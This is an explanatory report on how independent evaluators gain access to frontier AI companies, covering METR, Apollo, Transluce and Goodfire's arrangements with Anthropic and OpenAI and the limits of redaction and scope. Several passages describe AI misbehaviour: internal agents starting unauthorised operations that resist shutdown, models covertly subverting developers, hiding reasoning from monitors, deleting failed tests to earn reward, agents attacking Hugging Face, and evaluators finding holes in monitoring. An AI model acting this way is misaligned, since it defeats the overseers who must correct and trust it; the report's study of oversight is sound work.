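Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator might work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and that access to its activations makes it easier to copy. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a real cyber attack. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. The developer's staff must also set up the access and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a release, and a long test can delay the release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the large developers, accepts that outside assessments can add independence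 and expertise, but endorses them only "where appropriate".

A developer can give evaluators white-box access without handing over the weights. It can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run approved tools on it, or have them work at its offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trial by Anthropic and UK AISI of secure computing hardware that protects the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the company. The trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use, so the technique is not yet ready for frontier models. Restricted accounts and work at the developer's offices are older methods that other industries already use for sensitive inspections.

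European officials may get deep access before private evaluators do. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules on the European Commission's power to test models. The draft would let the Commission ask for a model's weights, the computing infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. That is close to the parity Apollo wants, but it would apply only when the Commission itself decides to evaluate a model.

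### How far to trust the conclusion

An evaluator with complete access to one model could still know little about the company, which might be using a more capable model internally or might change the filters a week after the test. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company's safety and security. Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit whose aim, he writes in *The Launch of AVERI*, is to make audits of frontier AI "effective and universal".

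| | Duration | Main evidence | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests, selected documents and the company's own statements | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper tests, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews and repeats of some internal tests | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
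| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that even well-funded experts have not foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

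The missing score of 19 shows how these levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor might accept the score of 3, because a few weeks of black-box testing may not be enough to find the better tools and the company's documents don't mention them. An AAL-2 auditor would read some of the logs. If 50 test runs were on file and the auditor picked 10 at random, the auditor would have a one in five chance of opening the run that scored 19. Interviewing the right engineer could improve those odds. An AAL-3 auditor would have access to all 50 runs. If the company had deleted one, the auditor would need either luck or the tamper-evident logs of AAL-4 to notice.

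The two scales therefore can't be matched level for level. An evaluator with AL3 access to a single model for five weeks would know that model very well, but would lack the time and the view of the company that AAL-3 requires. The two papers also place *logits*, the raw scores from which the word probabilities come, at different levels. Brundage and colleagues let an AAL-1 auditor see them, while Charnock and colleagues put them in AL2's grey-box category. An evaluator who reports "level 1 access" would need to say which scale that refers to.

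Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They think the two highest levels aren't yet feasible, and that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if serious investment started soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but $1 million would be 0.05% of the hypothetical developer's $2 billion annual revenue, so the fee alone is unlikely to stop a large company. Companies' reluctance to show outsiders their internal records seems a more likely obstacle.

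The AI Evaluator Forum set a minimum standard for access instead of graded levels. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an event page for the launch, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluators working in the public interest. Its standard, AEF-1, contains "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the property the evaluator is testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators receive the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the company's earlier test results and any known weaknesses, where relevant. A test for sandbagging might need far more of this than a test of whether the model insults its users. That flexibility is sensible, but it means the evaluator and the company have to argue over what is "sufficient" each time.

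### What developers have given

Companies rarely publish their agreements with evaluators. The best comparison is a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which asked developers what access they had given for their leading models of 2025. OpenAI gave the fullest answer. For GPT-5, it named nine outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research, both government institutes and a team at Microsoft, which is a large investor in OpenAI. Some testers got the model with its filters off, and some got a helpful-only version. The testers saw early versions as well as release candidates, and the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks.

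| Company and model | Deepest access that any outside tester got | Longest continuous access before release | Did the company name its testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only version, no filters | Two to three weeks | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box access, no filters | Three to five weeks | No |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only version, no filters | More than five weeks | No |
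| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only version, no filters | Not given | Yes, a Chinese government institute |

On the scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed later, the access OpenAI gave to the model was roughly AL1. METR could also read GPT-5's chain of thought, and OpenAI assured it that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. But the three weeks of access amounted to 15 working days, short of the 20 in AL1. It is also unclear from the answer which testers got which version, so some may have had much less access. And OpenAI had deployed the model widely to its own staff before the outside tests finished, so those tests could not have prevented an accident inside the company.

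xAI answered that it gave outside evaluators "more than five weeks" of access. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 working days. If xAI's answer is correct, that statement was wrong, since five weeks is 25 working days. But xAI did not name any evaluator, so readers cannot check its answer by asking one how long the access lasted or what it included.

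Published dates are a second source on testing time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the original sources. Other evidence supports two of the entries. According to the list, METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and tested it for three weeks, which fits OpenAI's answer to the survey. The list also gives 22 September 2025, seven days before release, as the date UK AISI received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The survey gives the same date, and Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate the model.

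A week is enough to run tests an evaluator already has, but usually too short to build new ones, repeat failures or find out why a surprising result occurred. The evaluator may then have to settle for a shallow result or none. The list also includes shorter and more recent periods, such as three working days for UK AISI with Claude Opus 4.6, but these come from an AI model's reading of the system cards and still need to be checked against them. The list omits models whose developers disclosed no testing period, so it can't show what is normal in the industry.

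### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried a different arrangement, assessing companies and the models they used internally without waiting for a product release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, covers the danger that AI agents working inside a company might start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

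The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought, which many public products show only in summary or not at all. Each company also gave METR unpublished information on what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR combined this with its own tests, public sources and the results of an exercise in which one of its staff tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

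METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided what unpublished information of theirs METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is more than 300 pages long. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations of this kind, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

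The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only small changes in response, to improve accuracy or add information. But the companies kept two other powers over the result.

They could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal in the report only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It states that, apart from the cases it noted, it left out nothing important to those conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, although METR is at least not the organisation that wanted the information removed.

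A company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies with the most alarming results would be the most likely to leave, so the results from the four that stayed could make the industry look safer than it is. The option to withdraw may also have persuaded some of them to join a pilot whose results they couldn't predict. Four competitors stayed even though the report's conclusion was rather worrying, which suggests that they didn't treat withdrawal as a way to avoid all criticism.

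METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It did not object to many of the removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusion, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings but wants clearer standards in future for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

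METR's access to the models seems to have been fairly ordinary by the standards of Charnock and colleagues. They place raw chains of thought in AL1, and METR's summary does not mention activations or fine-tuning. METR also received two unusual kinds of access, to models in internal use and to information about how companies used and monitored them, which an evaluator needs to judge risks inside the company. The pilot had some of the breadth of AAL-2, as Brundage and colleagues define it, but it lasted about a month and relied heavily on what the companies chose to supply.

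### Reviewing the company's own argument

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. In such a review, the evaluator checks whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. This requires less access than a full test because the company has already collected the evidence, and it can expose mistakes that a test of the model might miss.

METR reviewed a pilot report from the summer of 2025 on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. On 12 March 2026, it published a review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it published a review of Anthropic's argument, made in its February 2026 risk report, that Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

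Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how its model was being used. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk, because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording of the questions may have influenced the replies. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a small survey, since one answer among 20 is worth five percentage points. METR also criticised Anthropic's reasoning for concentrating on full automation and overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

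METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated an important part of its research might well keep quiet about it.

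METR agreed with Anthropic, but most of what its review found went beyond that agreement. A company can reach a correct conclusion by a poor argument, and may then reuse that argument for a stronger model, for which the conclusion is wrong. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

METR published two versions of this review, one of Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one that anticipated the changes Anthropic planned to make. It recommended that readers use the first. If METR had published only the second, the public might have seen a corrected report with a milder review and never learned how weak the original argument was.

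## Evaluators working inside the companies

When METR reviews a company's risk report, it mostly sees the evidence the company chose to collect. In October 2026 it asked developers to let its researchers look for evidence themselves. Ideally, they would use a developer's code and computing systems, including the code that trains the models, much as an employee working on the same questions would, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 14 October METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

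Each request addresses a different way evidence can go missing. At the invented developer, whose model solved 3 of 40 hacking exercises in one run and 19 in another, an assessor with an employee's access could search the test records and find both runs. If someone had deleted the records of the second run, the engineer who ran it might mention it in a private interview, but probably not with a manager in the room. Timely publication matters because the score of 19 is much less useful to readers once the company has replaced the model. If the company insisted on removing that score from the report, readers would at least learn from a statement about redactions that something was missing.

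Training code can reveal problems that no test has caught yet. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If the scoring code gives full marks to a program that only appears to work, training may teach the model to cheat. An assessor who reads that code could notice the flaw before anyone sees the model cheat.

### Anthropic's three tiers

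The day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish conclusions about the risks.

Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The risk assessment teams are a sensible comparison, since METR is checking their work. But an engineer who trains the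 models may see things that those teams never do, so what "employee-like" access covers depends a good deal on which employees are used as the comparison.

CNA reports that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News reports that Anthropic may remove these from a report. Both accounts could be right, but the difference matters because METR can know how much an omission affects its conclusions only if it has seen the omitted material.

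All three restrictions have ordinary reasons, but each could also hide something relevant to risk. Customers' conversations are private, but they would also show misuse of a model. A company may ask its lawyers to run the inquiry into a serious incident, which could make the frankest account of what went wrong legally privileged. Architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, but a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading that reasoning.

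Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what was removed. METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

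Five days later, METR published a review conducted under the older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions. Still, reviewers may write more cautiously when they know a company can block their work.

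The new terms may be less generous than they sounded. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report from this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the company had announced.

Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. CNA does not name any evaluators in the middle tier.

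Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate models, test them adversarially and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

The lowest tier can serve as a trial, letting both sides build trust before the company shares more sensitive material. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current one. But Anthropic decides who gets more access, so an evaluator who hopes for it has some reason to be less critical of the company in its first report.

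### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own question to answer. According to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved at different points in training). Each assessor's access depends on its question.

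Apollo Research has perhaps the most ambitious assignment. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, which amount to this:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
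- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan something covert without leaving any trace in its reasoning, a clean record would prove little, because OpenAI might have missed the attempts. The claim about training needs other evidence. If a model deletes a test its code has failed, conceals this and receives full marks, training has rewarded covert misbehaviour, and Apollo would probably have to search the training records to find out. OpenAI will provide relevant training data, records of its interventions in training, selected models and the behaviour its monitors flagged.

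Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns from employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at the invented developer told Apollo about the 19 over lunch. Apollo could publish the number if it then found the run in the logs. Otherwise, it would have to ask the company for confirmation, and if the company declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken or repeat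 rumours. But this one gives the company a say over whether an employee's account becomes public evidence, and the account may matter most when the records are missing.

METR will examine a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. It will use the run's checkpoints, monitoring records, and records of what the model did in training and testing to look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within those limits, but the assessment would not cover a serious problem in a smaller run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to Mowshowitz. The two sides have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

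Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment tests instead of testing the models directly. The tests cover *post-training*, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. The invented developer's 40 exercises show why this check is useful. If they were badly chosen, a low score would give unwarranted reassurance even if the company reported it honestly. Transluce will see selected models, the tests and their results, and documents from OpenAI's *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

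OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would learn how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. That could be more revealing than the first assessment, because a company can run excellent tests and still ignore the results.

Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will analyse models' internals to help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right. The work may make the models safer, but Goodfire would be poorly placed to judge a training process it had helped improve.

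| | Task and time | Access to materials and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with a team of six | Systems roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Anthropic has no veto but can redact; METR can publicly question redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
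| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, with a team of six for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, and limits apply to what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a monitoring assessment may follow | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Public reporting expected |
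| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests, over six weeks; about eight more weeks planned | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents; researchers whom OpenAI approves | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Models' internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

### Measured against Altman's promise

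In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Employees can usually follow a problem from one project to another, ask colleagues about it, read old discussions and come back to it the next year. OpenAI's assessors will be able to do much less of this.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. This is consistent with the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, in which OpenAI offers Apollo and Transluce "researchers who can provide context" but mentions no such contact for METR. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might lead an engineer worried about a hidden test result to stay quiet.

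None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, the chat service its staff use. Chat messages often include things that staff leave out of formal documents. The engineers at the invented developer might never have written a report on the second run, but they would very likely have told each other about the 19. An assessor with access to the chat could search for the name of the test. Without access, the assessor has to know whom to ask, and the company has to approve that person.

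OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessments, wrote that OpenAI was giving access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. That appears to be true, and few outsiders have seen records from a frontier company's largest training run. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

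The lack of a standard is a weaker defence. Anthropic had no standard to follow either, and a month earlier it had given METR office space and broad access to its systems. A standard is also unlikely to develop unless companies try out different kinds of access. Security or confidentiality would have been more convincing reasons for OpenAI to give for keeping assessors out of its chat.

Former employees give a less flattering explanation. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "Nobody had a good answer". All three researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from that promise. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for the dismissals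 was improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration. He takes no position on whether they were justified. The researchers may have a grievance about losing their jobs, but the published terms support their view of the agreements.

The dismissals could also make the new programme less effective. If employees believe that colleagues lost their jobs for telling outsiders too much, they may say less to an assessor even when OpenAI has approved the conversation.

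Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, also objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. The terms can differ for good reason, since Goodfire needs a model's internals for its work and Transluce needs test results. But the differences leave gaps between the assignments, and OpenAI has agreed where those gaps will be.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the largest gap, and such checks were central to Amodei's proposal. OpenAI has arranged several tests and a review of its testing methods, but no audit of the company. It said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks for much less than Altman promised. These agreements may therefore meet the Accord's terms, but they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

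Mowshowitz is still glad the agreements exist, and he quotes another critic, Nathan Calvin, who considers them a reasonable first step. Transluce's second assessment should provide an early sign of whether OpenAI intends to give evaluators deeper access. If Transluce learns how test results affect releases, that will be a substantial improvement on its first six weeks.

### Can six people cover a laboratory?

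Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Karpf had already objected that evaluators lack the inspectors' legal backing. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, raised the more practical problem of staffing. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he wrote in a comment published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. Rotation presumably helps because an examiner who spends years beside the same bankers may start to think like them, and the same could happen to an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic.

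Krell also thinks that giving METR's team the same access as an employee will leave it with more material than it can handle. Six people would have to read internal reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results while also designing evaluations. In his experience, two security auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but don't examine the rest.

A small team can evidently find serious weaknesses quickly when it has a specific target. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises, each three weeks long, in which evaluators attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. At Anthropic, one METR employee found several novel vulnerabilities in a subset of those systems. At OpenAI, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several.

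It is much harder for a small team to show that nothing else is wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 relevant records and six people have time to read 200, chosen at random. If only one record contains evidence of a problem, they have a 20% chance of finding it. If ten records show the company hiding bad results, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The team would probably notice a widespread practice but miss a single hidden event. A tip from an employee could greatly improve those odds, so restricting conversations with staff does more damage when the team is small.

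Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. METR should be able to hire some of them, since by August it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. But there may not be enough qualified people, and companies may not admit them.

A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would resist or escape human control. More staff would not remove this difference between AI and banking. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly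 confirm or refute.

If Cotra is right, embedded evaluators are for now more like researchers than bank examiners, because they must work out what to measure as well as measure it. This strengthens OpenAI's reply about standards as it applies to methods, but not to staff and Slack. Apollo's four claims are a modest step towards what she thinks is missing. The claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use is specific enough that a single clear example would refute it.

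### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had far less time than Apollo will have. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had two days on site at OpenAI. The company then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. That is at most 18 person-days of work, compared with roughly 500 for Apollo's six people over four months.

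The three investigators could not have read everything themselves. At one record a minute for eight hours a day, they would have got through fewer than 9,000 records in six days, with no time left to think about them or interview anyone. They wrote that the volume of material meant they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, and warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

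After the report came out on 26 August, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote more bluntly that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. A person can correct some of these faults by checking what the agent wrote against the original record. But if the agent passed over an important record without mentioning it, nobody may ever look at it. The investigation is therefore better evidence for what it found than for there being nothing else to find.

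Greenblatt also said that he lacked good ways to understand what AI agents are doing and trying to achieve when several work together, as they did in the attack. With more days on site, the investigators could have read more records and checked more of the AI's work, but extra time alone would not have given them a way to determine what a group of agents was trying to do.

METR did not present the investigation as comprehensive, and its title in METR's *Featured Research* begins "Brief independent investigation". On 28 July, METR had already outlined what questions a thorough outside investigation of such behaviour should answer, what access investigators might need and how they should share the results. Six days was probably enough to establish some important facts while they were still fresh. The short duration also gave OpenAI's critics a concrete reason to ask for longer access in later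 agreements.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta came closest to these arrangements in early 2026, when they took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot. They gave METR broader access in some ways than OpenAI did in its later agreement, which covers a single training run. But the pilot lasted only about a month. A team that stays at a company can watch how it behaves as its models change and return to a question when new evidence appears.

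xAI has given METR access to its models and free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, according to METR. This helps evaluators run tests that would otherwise be expensive, but it is much less than a place inside the company. METR names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners in pilot risk assessments, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, but does not include xAI in that list.

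All three companies promised to hire an external auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026 when they signed the White House Accord. The Accord does not require them to give that person a desk, a company laptop or permission to talk to engineers of their choice.

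## Who chooses the evaluators and controls what they publish

Each company that signed the Accord will choose its own auditor or evaluator. An evaluator chosen this way may be honest and still leave the public with a false impression. An evaluator's independence depends largely on who selects it, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work and who approves the text. A company can give up control over one of these and keep the other three, so calling an evaluator "independent" tells readers little unless they know which ones the company still controls.

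Suppose the invented developer is considering five evaluators for its 40 hacking exercises. All five are honest, but they differ in skill and budget, and would get scores of 3, 7, 11, 16 and 19. If the developer knows their earlier work, it can guess which one will get the lowest score and hire that evaluator, who then accurately reports a 3. If an official had picked the evaluator at random, there would have been an 80% chance of a higher score.

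Money can influence how evaluators word their results even when it doesn't influence the test. An evaluator who got a 3 could write "we found no evidence that the model can carry out a serious attack" or "our tests were too weak to show whether it can". Both sentences are true, but an evaluator who writes the first is more likely to get a contract to test next year's model.

The company could also hire the best of the five and ask only whether the product's filters block requests for attack code. If they do, the evaluator will correctly say so, and the company can announce that its model passed an independent test, even though nobody asked what the model can do with the filters off. Or the evaluator might find the 19 and report it, and the company could remove it as confidential. Every remaining sentence would be true, but readers would think the model less dangerous than the evaluator does.

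### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how these forms of control work in practice. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for each new danger.

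METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That is just over 11 weeks, so accounts of nearly three months inside the company exaggerate slightly. The assessment was separate from the embedded programme of employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October, and began well before it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's broad right to redact in this assessment is therefore weak evidence about whether it will keep its promise to METR's embedded team to make only narrow redactions.

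METR had unusually deep access to information. According to extracts from its report in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computation used in training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of subjects, which were agreed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often and helped collect and analyse the data.

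The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

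METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the current acceleration. It estimated that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that customers can't use, so someone with access only to released models could easily have missed part of the change.

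The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them around 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain is different from the whole company's. For example, if AI makes half the work on a project 12 times faster but the other half takes as long as before, perhaps because researchers still have to wait for experiments, the whole project goes only about 1.85 times faster (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85).

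### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages to redact. METR could tell readers what access it had, whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a passage that thezvi quotes, METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though this does not mean that most of the report is missing.

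The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can still see the benchmark trend, which supports the claim that progress has sped up. But Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have much less evidence for judging METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR said that its understanding of bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information and that it was not confident in its current view, so an outside scientist would particularly want to see the evidence for this conclusion.

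METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence. So even a reader who trusts METR completely doesn't know how another competent group would have interpreted the same data.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that the details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought the company had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

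The report was awkward for Anthropic because it showed the company accelerating its AI development while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. METR had also reviewed the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

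But Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may welcome news that a company's products are improving twice as fast. It is therefore hard to say which conclusion would have better served Anthropic's commercial interests. This is a reason to publish the evidence even when the conclusion seems to embarrass the company that invited the evaluator.

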